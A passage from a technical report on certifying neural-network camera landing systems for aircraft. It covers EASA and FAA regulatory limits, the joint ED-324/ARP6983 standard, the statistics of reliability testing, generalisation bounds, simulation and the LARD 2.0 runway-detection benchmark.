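A developer can merge boxes or leave out combinations that cannot occur, but then somebody has to judge which ones matter. The boxes also cover only the parameters that somebody thought of. A road that looks like a runway from one direction will not show up as an empty box unless "roads nearby" is a parameter. EASA gives little help in choosing the parameters. Researchers at the German Aerospace Center built their own method for describing the domain in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) because they found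 no further guidance for developers.

EASA also requires explainability. Engineers and investigators need to understand how the model produces its results, and pilots need enough information in flight to judge whether to rely on it. Where engineers cannot fully understand a model, EASA expects additional safety measures to cover the remaining risk. For a landing system, the natural measure is a backup, so learning assurance in its present form does not remove the need for one.

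### Europe's limits

EASA sorts learned systems by how much they leave to people. A Level 1 system assists a person, a Level 2 system can act under a person's oversight, and a Level 3 system acts with little or no human involvement. These AI levels are separate from assurance levels, which depend on how much harm a failure could do. A small drone that photographs crops on its own might be at AI Level 3 but need only a low assurance level. A network that lands a passenger aircraft with no pilot is also at AI Level 3, but at assurance level A.

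EASA set its first formal requirement in April 2022, after applicants had proposed putting neural networks into aircraft systems. It used a special condition, an extra requirement that an authority imposes when its existing rules don't adequately cover a novel feature. The special condition, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), refers to the rules for small aeroplanes, which lacked adequate provisions on explainability and ethics. Its main requirement is that applicants show they meet every applicable objective in EASA's concept paper on Level 1 systems. This made the objectives, which had only been guidance, compulsory for the projects it applied to. The special condition did not list any forbidden uses.

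Bezzecchi and colleagues report that, under a separate policy, EASA will at first accept only applications whose learned constituents contain no items at assurance level A or B. This is the restriction that matters most for landing. Developers must also use supervised learning (training on examples with known answers) and finish the training before the system flies. EASA cites the limited operating experience with machine learning and the lack of an accepted assurance technique for the most critical uses. It intends to revisit the restriction as techniques improve.

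A second rule closes an obvious way around the first. EASA does not let a developer claim the usual reduction in level for independent parts merely by pairing a level C network with a conventional level A monitor. The rule is defensible because nobody yet knows how to measure precisely enough how often one event would cause both the network and its monitor to fail. As a result, a network gets less credit for having a good monitor than a radio receiver would.

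Europe is now turning guidance into regulation. On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications in response to the European Union's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers Level 1 and Level 2 systems. A landing system without any human oversight is Level 3, so the proposal would not cover it. The proposal may also exclude such a system on a second ground. 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on a drone-rules website, reports that the scope clause leaves out systems with the potential for catastrophic failure and systems that continue learning in service.

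None of this is in force yet. In *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, Ryan (2026) reports that EASA closed public comments in March 2026 and by September had not published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular fields, such as aircraft certification.

EASA's concept paper now goes further than its proposed rules. On 3 June 2026 the agency published Proposed Issue 03 of the paper, which EASA (2026) describes as the last one planned under its current AI roadmap. The new issue covers Level 3 systems, including operations in which the human is remote or absent, and adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards instead of from labelled examples. Both are relevant to landing, since a developer might want to train a network to fly the flare as well as to find the runway.

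Covering Level 3 widens the range of human roles but does not address the severity of failures, so it does not imply that EASA will accept level A. EASA's announcement does not mention the limit on assurance levels A and B. The closest public clue is in *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters of Issue 03. It describes a proposed "net safety benefit", under which a system that demonstrably makes flying safer overall could drop by one assurance level, though never for the most catastrophic failures. If that account is right, the idea might help a landing system that still has a pilot and whose failures are hazardous, but it would not help one without a backup.

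The same post describes "shadow operations", in which a system runs during real flights to gather data. A learned landing system could do this on aircraft that land by ILS, recording its output without influencing the landing. This would be an inexpensive way to collect evidence, but only at airports that have an ILS, and a camera would be most useful at airports without one.

### The FAA's case-by-case approach

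The FAA started later than Europe. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the United States as working from applications up to standards, whereas Europe starts with the standards. After meetings with industry in 2022 and 2023, the FAA published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024. It sets out principles instead of detailed certification rules. Under the roadmap, applicants should use existing processes except where these clearly fall short. They should begin with narrow, less critical functions, such as level D advice to pilots, and move up as confidence grows. The first approvals will go to models that stay fixed after training. Experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights are suitable for gaining experience.

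When an application raises a question that existing rules don't answer, the FAA settles it in an issue paper, a project-specific document that records the problem and how the applicant will show compliance.

Collins Aerospace, a maker of aircraft electronics, went through this process with a function that recommends a cruising altitude. Conventional software could already calculate the recommendation, but slowly, so Collins replaced it with a compact neural network. Collins chose this function because little could go wrong, since the network only advises the pilot, who makes the decision, and the function is at level D. Collins gave the FAA a paper describing the network and its operational design domain, the training data and procedure, and test results showing that the trained model met its requirements. Collins and the FAA then agreed on a method of compliance, which the FAA recorded in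 an approved issue paper. Being a small part of a larger system did not loosen the usual requirements for the network, which matches EASA's rule.

The Collins case is progress because it shows that an authority will accept evidence about training data in place of some of the evidence it expects for hand-written code. It is weak evidence about landing, partly because level D is three steps below level A and partly because the Collins network imitates an existing calculation. Engineers can run the original software on any combination of inputs and see how far the network's answer differs. They have no such reference for pictures of a runway. They can test only the pictures they have, and they need to know where the runway was when the camera took each one.

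A poor altitude recommendation wastes fuel at worst, provided that the pilot checks it, but during a landing the pilot runs out of time for such checks.

### The joint standard and its ceiling

The committee behind the 2021 statement of concerns has also been writing a standard that both authorities could accept, just as both accept DO-178C for ordinary software. The new standard is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It would turn the W-shaped process into a list of objectives, with more objectives for components whose failure would do more harm.

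The first edition of the ARP6983 / ED-324 standard stops at level C. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, a developer would first carry out an ordinary functional hazard assessment and could not use the standard if the result was higher than level C. The committee says it set this limit to guard against the uncertainties of a novel technology. Bezzecchi and colleagues say the committee, which includes the regulators and works by consensus, has not agreed on any guidance for levels A and B. In the presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE promise a second edition that covers more techniques, such as reinforcement learning, but they do not promise higher levels.

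*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) reports that developers have shown machine learning to be compatible with conventional assurance up to level C, for example in a system that reads runway signs, but that standard verification methods are insufficient above that level. It also cites a review of certification approaches that found no single method is enough at every level. Mathematical proofs, runtime monitors and design restrictions each meet only some of the objectives.

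The standard, ED-324, was due in June 2026 and has probably not appeared. SAE's first ballot on the draft drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee scheduled a second ballot for March 2026. In August 2026, *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* still cited the 2025 consultation draft. EUROCAE's news page for September 2026, which accompanies Taylor's *NEWSblog September 2026*, announces consultations on four other drafts but not the publication of ED-324. This is weak evidence, since September's news might not mention a summer publication. But publication would change little for landing without a backup, because the first edition would not apply to it.

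### Complaints about delay and divergence

Manufacturers complain that the process is slow. The joint committee began work in 2019. In October 2024, EASA's AI programme manager said the framework made it possible to certify a first Level 1 system in 2025 (Dubois, 2024, *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*). Bezzecchi and colleagues likewise expected the first approvals by the end of 2025. In September 2026, EASA (2026) described its AI work to a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, listing concept papers, a proposed regulation and research projects, but no approved system. The candidates for early approval are modest. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois names runway-overrun warnings, followed by the detection of other aircraft.

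The other complaint is that a manufacturer may have to go through certification twice. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that separate American and European processes would raise costs so much that companies would probably not use machine learning at all. They want the authorities to run joint pilot projects and accept each other's findings under the existing US-EU safety agreement.

The authorities disagree about more than timing. The FAA worries that the joint standard puts too much weight on how developers build a model and too little on the finished product. It wants requirements, and evidence, for properties of the deployed model such as:

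- how closely its outputs match the known answers
- the error to expect on new inputs, and the confidence in each output
- how much the output changes when the input changes slightly
- whether the data cover all valid inputs
- what the model does with inputs from outside its operational design domain

The FAA's concern is fair for a landing system, because even perfect training records do not establish how far from the centre line the aircraft will touch down. But measured errors are only as reliable as the test images, and process records are needed to check where those images came from and what they leave out. A convincing case for landing would need both measured errors and process records, so it would be worthwhile for a developer to prepare for the stricter authority on each point.

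EASA fears that the standard will arrive too late to support the rules the AI Act obliges it to write, which is almost the opposite of the FAA's concern. Warwick, in *EASA Takes New Path To Certifying Safety-Critical AI For Aviation*, attributes much of the trouble to the very different ways Europe and the United States make rules. The two agencies have promised closer contact, and in June 2026 they said their leaders would regularly review certification pathways and flight deck automation (Ryan, 2026, *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*).

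The regulators have reasons for going slowly. EASA told the September conference that introducing AI must not lower safety expectations. It said that a model may be sensitive to changes in its surroundings, that people may trust it too much or too little, and that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. Some in the industry want more caution. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots and so has an interest in the outcome, says in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that human operators must remain the only decision-makers, and it warns against rules that could seem to give AI operational authority.

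The complaints about delays and duplicated work are partly irrelevant to landing without a backup, because these problems mostly affect systems at levels C and D. If the two authorities agreed on everything, manufacturers could sell advisory systems sooner, but there would still be no method for level A.

### What the limits mean for landing

The table applies the severity classes for misleading guidance to four possible roles of the same network.

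| Role of the network | Severity of misleading output | Assurance level | Within the C and D limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output recorded while an ILS steers | No safety effect | E | Below it, so the limit is no obstacle |
| Advises a pilot flying by hand in clear daylight | Major | C | Yes |
| Steers through the flare while a pilot watches | Hazardous or catastrophic | B or A | No |
| Steers to touchdown with no backup | Catastrophic | A | No |

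It is harder to assign an assurance level to a network that steers while an independent ILS checks it, because an error by the network alone leads only to a go-around. Under EASA's rule against reducing levels, the network would probably keep the level of the whole landing function, which puts it outside the limit. The developer would do better to let the ILS steer and the network check, because a false alarm from the network then causes only a go-around, and a missed alarm leaves the aircraft no worse off than it is today.

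EASA's 2024 concept paper includes a visual landing guidance system from the company Daedalean among its worked examples. The paper's guidance is intended to help applicants and is not definitive. There are three obstacles to removing the instrument-landing backup, and they are easy to confuse.

Neither the 2022 special condition nor the FAA's roadmap prohibits learned landing systems whatever the evidence. EASA's refusal of levels A and B has much the same effect as a ban while it lasts, since an airline cannot carry passengers on an aircraft that EASA won't certify. But EASA describes this policy as initial and can relax it without new legislation. The position could become firmer if the proposed European specifications exclude systems with catastrophic potential, because such systems would then have no route to certification under the new framework until EASA amended it.

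The larger obstacle is the lack of a means of compliance, which is a method that an authority accepts as proof that a system meets a requirement. A law can require that a catastrophic failure be extremely improbable without specifying how to show this for a neural network. In the United States, a developer could propose a method for level A through an issue paper, and no published rule obliges the FAA to refuse. But the developer would have to invent the method and persuade the FAA that it works, and the nearest precedent is the Collins agreement at level D. The committee could probably agree on level C but not level A because the error rate permitted at level C can be high enough to measure in tests, while the rate permitted at level A is so low that testing alone may never demonstrate it.

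The last obstacle is the developer's own caution. Collins chose to start with something less ambitious than it could have. Developers of landing systems can fly uncertified equipment on test aircraft under separate permissions, and they have done so with pilots on board. An authority would have a say in any test flight without a pilot or other backup, but a company that has never asked to make such a flight has judged the risk for itself. New regulations would not change that judgement unless the company also had better evidence that the network works.

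## How many landings would demonstrate the required reliability

The most direct evidence that a landing system works is a long run of landings without a failure. A short run proves little, because a system that fails once in 1,000 approaches still has a 90% chance of completing 100 in a row. The required length depends on the failure rate the developer wants to rule out.

### Landings without a failure

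If a system fails on each approach with probability $p$, independently of other approaches, it has a probability of $(1-p)^n$ of completing $n$ approaches without a failure. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below $p$, the developer needs a run so long that a system with rate $p$ would complete it only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

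The approximation works for small $p$ because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

A test that allows one failure has to be longer than one that allows none. It needs about $4.7/p$ approaches for a system with failure rate $p$ to have only a 5% chance of failing at most once. Allowing two failures raises this to about $6.3/p$.

The table shows how long such runs would take for a small airline and for all the world's airlines combined. Xwing's cargo airline made more than 400 flights a week in 2023, according to Durand and colleagues, and the world's airlines make roughly 40 million a year.

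| Rate to rule out, per approach | Approaches, no failures | Approaches, one failure | No-failure run at 400 flights a week | No-failure run using all the world's flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 47,000 | 17 months | 7 hours |
| 10⁻⁵ (major) | 300,000 | 470,000 | 14 years | 3 days |
| 10⁻⁷ (hazardous) | 30 million | 47 million | 1,400 years | 9 months |
| 10⁻⁹ (catastrophic) | 3 billion | 4.7 billion | 144,000 years | 75 years |

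No one could complete the 10⁻⁹ run, but a large airline could complete the 10⁻⁵ run. A hundred airliners making five landings a day would complete 300,000 approaches in 20 months, with the network recording its output while an ILS steers.

A system that meets the requirement can also fail the test by chance. A system with a true failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per approach, ten times better than the 10⁻⁵ limit, still has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 300,000 approaches. To have a 90% chance of no failures, the system has to be nearly 30 times better than the limit.

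Statistically, a single failure lengthens the test by a little over half. In practice it adds more testing than that, because the developer will want to correct the cause, and the earlier approaches did not test the corrected system. If the failure would have been catastrophic, it probably defeats the reliability claim, because the FAA does not accept a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ that experience contradicts.

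### What counts as a trial

The formula holds only if the test approaches resemble the ones the system will fly in service, in the same proportions. Landings without failure in Arizona sunshine are poor evidence of reliability in a Norwegian winter. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and Daedalean, treats this match as a prerequisite for any performance guarantee on new data. Recognising each failure also requires an accurate, independent record of the aircraft's position.

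Developers often report results per image, which makes a test look much larger than it is. Suppose a camera records 50,000 images during 250 approaches, 200 on each, and the network makes no errors. If the images were independent, the developer could claim an error rate below 6 in 100,000 images. But errors tend to cluster within an approach. A standard correction for clustered samples is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

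where $n$ is the number of images, $m$ is the number per approach and $\rho$ is the correlation between errors on the same approach. With $\rho=0.1$, the 50,000 images are worth about 2,400 independent ones, and with $\rho=0.5$ about 500. If errors always affect a whole approach, they are worth 250, and the developer can claim only that fewer than about 1.2% of approaches fail. Even that is generous if all 250 approaches used one runway in the same month.

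Xwing's certification data, which its engineers kept apart from the training data, consisted of 3,488 images from nine flights. Had the network made no errors on them, the image count would suggest an error rate below about 1 in 1,200. Nine clean flights, with one landing each, would rule out only failure rates above 28%. (For so few trials the exact formula is necessary, because $3/n$ gives 33%.)

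The system must also stay the same throughout the test. Engineers who fix an error in conventional code can often trace which other functions the change affects. Retraining can alter any of a neural network's weights, so a network retrained to handle wet runways may get worse on dry ones. If the developer retrains after 200,000 approaches without a failure, those approaches are evidence about the old network, and a cautious authority would restart the count at zero.

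Running the stored images through the new network recovers some of the evidence without new flights. This works only if the network doesn't steer, since steering affects what the camera sees next. Repeatedly reusing the images also weakens the evidence they provide. Cima and colleagues warn that evaluating several models on the same test set can invalidate the guarantee unless developers carefully control this reuse. If 20 versions have exactly the failure rate that the test should rule out, each has a 5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes would be 64% if their results were independent, and the developer would naturally choose that one.

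### Why testing stops short of one in a billion

The classic statement of the problem is *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993). They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy would take an average of 1.14 million years to produce a failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

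Butler and Finelli also examined whether developers could extrapolate from the improvement as they correct errors. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first correction to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 corrections, but finding the last of those errors would take about 340,000 years. Extrapolation is even harder to justify for a network, because retraining may introduce new errors while removing old ones.

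Butler and Finelli found that testers can complete enough trials to demonstrate the required reliability only if a system receives inputs rarely and each test runs quickly. A system with one input a day and a test lasting a tenth of a second would need 1.3 years of testing. They excluded flight control, which processes ten or more inputs a second.

If a whole approach counts as one trial, computing power is no longer the main obstacle to running enough trials. Ten thousand computers, each simulating 80-second approaches in real time, would complete 3 billion in about nine months. But the formula requires approaches drawn from real operations, so simulated ones count only to the extent that the simulator is realistic.

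Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". Butler and Finelli saw two unattractive options: accepting a less demanding target or giving up on measuring reliability by experiment. Authorities in effect gave up measurement for conventional software at level A, but they can't yet do so for a network because they have no accepted process for developing one at that level.

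In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, written at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, Ashmore (2014) argues that measuring software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require it, and developers who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. For landing, this is a good reason to measure a network's failure rate down to 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, even if nobody can measure it down to 10⁻⁹.

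### Starting from prior evidence

The calculation so far leaves out everything an engineer knows before the test. Bayesian statistics includes that knowledge as a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates. The test results then update those probabilities.

A uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, doesn't help. If an engineer starts with this prior and then sees $n$ approaches without a failure, the probability of completing another $n$ without a failure is $(n+1)/(2n+1)$, or about one half. Littlewood and his colleague Lorenzo Strigini used a similar result to argue that a failure-free record justifies confidence only for a future period about as long as the record.

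A more confident prior can produce a very low estimated failure rate, but the estimate then comes mostly from the prior. Suppose an engineer is 90% sure that a system's failure rate is 10⁻⁹ per approach and gives a 10% chance to 10⁻⁵. After a million clean approaches, the probability of the higher rate falls to about 1 in 200,000, which practically rules it out. If the alternative is instead 10⁻⁷, a million clean approaches reduce its probability only from 10% to 9%, because a system that fails once in 10 million approaches would probably pass the same test. The average failure probability is then about 10⁻⁸, ten times the target.

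The engineer therefore needs some reason other than testing to rule out failure rates such as 10⁻⁷. A mathematical proof or a long record of similar products might provide that reason for a short piece of conventional code. But developers already know that a network that finds runways in photographs makes errors, so the available evidence is against ruling out such rates.

### Splitting the claim

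Another reply is to split the 10⁻⁹ requirement between two independent parts. In the fault tree discussed earlier, the network gives misleading output in 10⁻⁴ of approaches, and a check misses 10⁻⁵ of those cases. Both figures look measurable, because demonstrating them would take 30,000 and 300,000 trials without a failure.

But the check is tested only when the network makes an error. To show that the check misses fewer than 1 in 100,000 errors, testers have to see it catch 300,000 of them. If the network makes one error in 10,000 approaches, collecting that many errors takes 3 billion approaches, the same number that splitting the claim was supposed to avoid. Testers can create artificial errors instead, for example by shifting the reported runway corners, but then they have to argue that these are as hard to catch as real ones.

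Butler and Finelli described the same problem for aircraft that run several versions of a program and vote on the outputs. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. A test lasting 100 years would most likely show no joint failures. An engineer who concluded that the versions were independent would claim a failure rate more than 300 times too low. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

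Butler and Finelli accept that physical faults are independent in hardware with separate housings, power supplies and electrical circuits. By the same reasoning, a network and an ILS receiver are much better candidates for independence than two networks using the same camera, because they fail from different physical causes. This favours keeping the ILS rather than replacing it with a second learned system.

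In a more promising version, the developer makes the check so simple that engineers can be, say, 99.9% sure it is perfect, which avoids the need to measure its failure rate. If the chance that the check has any flaw doesn't depend on the network's failure rate, the probability of an accident is at most 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³, or 10⁻⁷. That is still 100 times the target for catastrophic failures. "Perfect" also has to mean that the check catches every dangerous error, not just that its code contains no mistakes. Even flawless code for the shape check described earlier would miss the 30-metre error.

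### Bounds on errors with new data

Learning theory offers guarantees called generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a network can perform on new data than on its training data. One of the simplest applies to a network chosen from a finite number $H$ of possible networks and trained on $n$ independent examples. With probability $1-\delta$,

$$R\le\hat R+\sqrt{\frac{\ln H+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

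where $R$ is the true error rate and $\hat R$ is the error rate on the training data. The more networks the training could have produced, the greater the chance that the chosen one fits its examples by luck, so the bound becomes looser as $H$ grows.

A network with 7 million weights, each stored in 32 bits, can take $2^{224{,}000{,}000}$ forms. With 30,000 training images, the square-root term in the bound on the network's error rate comes to about 51. An error rate can't be greater than 1, so the bound is vacuous, meaning it rules out nothing.

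More refined bounds exist, and EASA paid for a study of whether they are useful in practice. Airbus Protect, France's national testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out the project, called MLEAP, and reported the results in EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024). They calculated several bounds for three aviation uses of machine learning:

| Use | Weights | Bounds after training |
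|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance for drones | About 13,000 | 0.008 to 0.1 |
| Finding dents in photographs of aircraft | 7 million | 15 to 4,642 |
| Transcribing air traffic control speech | 310 million | 7 to 16,425 |

The bounds for the two large networks were too loose to guarantee anything. Tight bounds would require more than a billion training examples. The engineers describe this as a scientific challenge, since large networks often do well on new data and existing theory can't explain why.

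The collision avoidance result was useful, but that task is unusually easy to cover with training examples. The networks replace a table of about 600 million entries, and each one trained on more than 13 million examples. A network that finds runways is much more like the dent detector. Even a tight bound would limit only the average error. The engineers point out that the scores for different collision avoidance commands can differ by as little as 1%, so a network with a small average error can still choose the wrong command. Similarly, a landing network with a small average error could still place one runway 30 metres too far left.

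Test data that developers have not used to train or select the network give a much better bound. This is the $3/n$ limit from the start of this section, which applies to a network of any size. Demonstrating the required reliability this way still takes billions of landings.

### Xwing's statistical verifier

Xwing tried to reduce the number of trials by choosing them carefully. Durand and colleagues built their certification argument for vision-based landing around an algorithm from Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*. It treats the network as a black box and works as follows:

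1. A flight simulator draws the runway from a chosen distance and glide slope angle, and the algorithm records whether the network detects it.
2. The algorithm fits a surrogate, a statistical model that predicts from the results so far whether the network will fail at other distances and angles, and how uncertain each prediction is.
3. It selects three more combinations to test. One is where the surrogate is most uncertain, one is on the predicted border between success and failure, and one is inside a predicted failure region. The selection favours combinations that are likely in service.
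4. After many rounds, it uses the surrogate to predict success or failure at 250,000 points on a grid, and calculates the share of expected operations in which the network would fail:

$$\hat P=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,g_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the likelihood of meeting combination $i$ in service, and $g_i$ is 1 if the surrogate predicts a failure and 0 otherwise.

Moss and colleagues tested 999 images in this way, and the network missed the runway in 571. They estimated the failure probability in expected operations at 5.8×10⁻³, or about 1 in 170, so sampling the same number of images at random from those operations would have produced only about six failures. On three artificial problems with known answers, the algorithm's estimates were within 1% of the truth.

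The algorithm is very good at finding failures, which helps developers improve a network, but it provides weaker evidence that the failure rate is low. The $3/p$ formula requires no assumption about where failures occur, whereas the surrogate relies on the network behaving similarly at nearby distances and angles. If the network fails in a small region between the tested points, the surrogate can miss it. Moss and colleagues give no confidence interval for the runway detector, so their estimate lacks the 95% confidence bound that a long run of landings without failure would provide.

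The estimate also depends on which approaches the developer expects. Moss and colleagues assumed glide slope angles averaging 3 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, while Durand and colleagues used 0.3 degrees. The smaller value lowers the assumed probability of an approach steeper than 4.5 degrees from 1 in 740 to 1 in 3.5 million. Moss and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends largely on such choices and recommend basing them on recorded flights.

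The calculation varied only distance and angle. Weather, time of day and choice of runway would each add another parameter. With ten parameters, an equally fine grid would need about 10²⁷ points, so a fuller analysis would need a different sampling method, as the researchers recognise.

Durand and colleagues stopped the algorithm after 33 rounds, or 99 images, and reported the same estimate of 5.8×10⁻³, which is 58 times their limit of 10⁻⁴ per approach. They stopped there to show what an applicant could do next, such as using the detector only within two nautical miles of the runway, improving the network, or flying some of the test points to check the simulator.

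Even the comparison with 10⁻⁴ is doubtful, because the algorithm samples individual images and the limit applies to whole approaches. The algorithm also counts only missed runways, not those detected in the wrong place.

The estimate is 5.8 million times the target of 10⁻⁹ for catastrophic failures. Durand and colleagues classed a missed runway as major rather than catastrophic, so they did not claim to meet that target. Even if a better network lowered the estimate to 10⁻⁹, that figure would come almost entirely from the assumed mix of approaches and the surrogate's predictions between test points. Checking it directly would still take 3 billion landings.

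## What simulation and synthetic images can show

For a landing camera, a simulator is realistic if the network makes the same kinds of errors on simulated images as on real ones, and makes them equally often. This is hard to show, but developers still begin in simulation, and many never move beyond it. A simulated crash does no damage, and developers can add snow or a failed sensor on demand and repeat the same approach exactly.

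Real images are scarcer than synthetic ones. The Airbus and University of Toulouse study *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection* (Chigot, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) had real images from only 27 airports, and many of the images looked alike. The researchers note that collecting images outside normal conditions can be dangerous.

The simulator also supplies the aircraft's true pose, which it needs to render the image. On a real flight, the pose has to be measured. Chigot and colleagues labelled their real images automatically from the GPS positions of the aircraft and the runways, so a badly calibrated camera put the label in the wrong place, and a cloud could leave a label on a hidden runway. Simulator data can also help with training. In *FalconWing* (2025), a neural network learned to land from camera images by imitating a conventional controller that received the model aircraft's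 true position from the simulator.

Simulation also lets engineers change one thing at a time. *PASS* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator that repeats the same approach with different weather, light or birds in front of the runway. Since the flight path and camera stay the same, any change in the network's error comes from the scene. The simulator can also move the runway in the stored database but not in the image, which reproduces the outdated database entry that could defeat both a landing system and its monitor.

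### Image benchmarks, closed loops and real hardware

An image benchmark is a fixed set of labelled pictures. The network estimates where the runway is in each one, and a program scores the estimates. The network's errors don't affect the next picture, so a benchmark can't show whether the aircraft would have recovered from them.

In a closed-loop simulation, the network's output steers a simulated aircraft, which determines what the camera sees next. Shoouri and colleagues started landings from a grid of 441 positions up to 10 metres off the correct path, and checked whether each landing stayed within limits on speed, descent rate and position. When the controller received the aircraft's true position, it tolerated offsets of 6 to 7 metres sideways and 8 to 9 metres vertically. With the camera in the loop, it tolerated only 4 to 6 metres sideways and 6 to 7 metres vertically. In some of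 the failures, the aircraft oscillated so much that the runway left the camera's view. No benchmark would have revealed these failures, because the network's own errors led to the images it couldn't process correctly.

A hardware-in-the-loop test replaces some of the simulated equipment with real equipment, such as the computer that will fly on the aircraft. One reason to do this is to check timing. At 140 knots an airliner covers 14 metres in a fifth of a second, so a position estimate that was correct for its image can be wrong by the time it arrives. The platform that Kraïem and colleagues used at the French research centre ONERA only partly meets this description. Separate computers draw the scene, calculate the aircraft's motion and estimate its position, all in real time, but the video comes from Microsoft Flight Simulator rather than an aircraft camera.

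### The LARD 2.0 benchmark

The best-known public benchmark began with *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023), which combined synthetic images from Google Earth with a smaller number of hand-labelled frames from real landing videos. Researchers at Stanford, among others, have trained landing networks on it. The original version covered only airports with a single runway, although airports with two or more handle 80% of commercial traffic.

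*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) extended the collection to 260 of the world's 300 busiest airports, with nearly 980 runways. The images of each approach come from up to five sources: three based on satellite photographs (Google Earth, Bing Maps and ArcGIS) and two flight simulators (X-Plane and Microsoft Flight Simulator). The team planned 30 images of each runway from each source, or about 147,000, and had about 110,000 left after removing faulty ones.

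The operational design domain is explicit, which is rare in this field:

- The aircraft is between 6,000 and 280 metres from the runway threshold.
- It is within 3 degrees of the centre line, on a path between 1.8 and 5.2 degrees steep.
- It may bank by up to 30 degrees far out, but only 10 degrees in the last 2,500 metres.
- The runway has standard threshold markings, and the weather is good.

On a normal 3-degree path, an aircraft 280 metres from the threshold is about 100 feet up. The benchmark therefore stops before the flare.

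The labels in a synthetic dataset are exact only after calibration. The public database of runway positions was typically wrong by a few metres, and each image source put the same runway in a slightly different place. To calibrate the labels, Bougacha and colleagues placed a virtual camera above every threshold in every source, trained a network to find the threshold markings, and used its output to calculate new coordinates.

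The networks were trained on half of the airports and tested on the other half, so all the test runways were new to them. They were versions of YOLO, a widely used family of fast object detectors. They only had to draw a box around each runway, the step before finding its corners. The score, average precision, runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a network misses runways or detects ones that aren't there. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box, measured as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, is large enough.

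A YOLOv8 network trained on runways inside the domain scored 0.967 when its boxes had to overlap the true ones by 50%, 0.812 when the requirement was 75%, and 0.697 averaged over a range of thresholds. A box of the right size passes the 50% test even if it is a third of its width too far to one side, which is 15 metres for a 45-metre runway seen from the centre line. Because a later step looks for the runway corners inside the box, this error would not pass straight into the guidance, and the benchmark does not measure guidance error.

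Bougacha and colleagues also tested runways just outside the domain, where some angle or distance exceeded its limit by no more than a factor of two. The same network found 4,632 of these 8,178 runways, although it had never trained on them as targets. A second network, trained on both groups, found 7,808. These results are encouraging for robustness, but they also show that a network does not stop detecting runways when the aircraft leaves the domain, so something else has to detect that it has left.

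To test how much the image source matters, Bougacha and colleagues trained eleven YOLOv11 networks: one on all five sources, five on a single source each, and five on all sources but one. The network trained on all five had the best average score. The network trained only on X-Plane did well on X-Plane images but poorly on images from the other sources, probably because it had learned how runways look in that simulator. ArcGIS and Bing Maps both lay flat satellite photographs over the terrain, and a network trained on either did well on the other but less well on sources with three-dimensional scenery. Networks trained on four sources did nearly as well on the fifth as the network trained on all five.

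That last result is the most encouraging for real flight, because a real camera is in effect another unfamiliar source. But all five sources are computer renderings in clear weather, and three rely on satellite photographs, so images from a real camera may differ from all five more than the five differ from one another.

### What a pixel is worth in metres

Simple geometry shows why the calculated distance is so uncertain far from the runway. Suppose a camera has a focal length of 2,000 pixels, which means that an object as wide as its distance from the camera would span 2,000 pixels. A runway of width $W$ at distance $Z$ then has a width in the image of

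$$w=\frac{fW}{Z}=\frac{2000\times45}{5000}=18\text{ pixels}$$

for a 45-metre runway 5 km away. To estimate the distance, the computer turns the formula round: $Z=fW/w$. If the network makes the runway 16 pixels wide instead of 18, the estimate is 5,625 metres. If it makes the runway 20 pixels wide, the estimate is 4,500 metres. An error of 2 pixels therefore shifts the estimated distance by roughly 550 metres.

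Sideways position is much less sensitive. If the network places the whole runway 2 pixels too far left, the estimated position shifts by only $2\times5000/2000=5$ metres. For a pixel error $\delta$, the two errors are approximately

$$\Delta Z\approx\frac{Z^2}{fW}\,\delta\qquad\text{and}\qquad\Delta X\approx\frac{Z}{f}\,\delta$$

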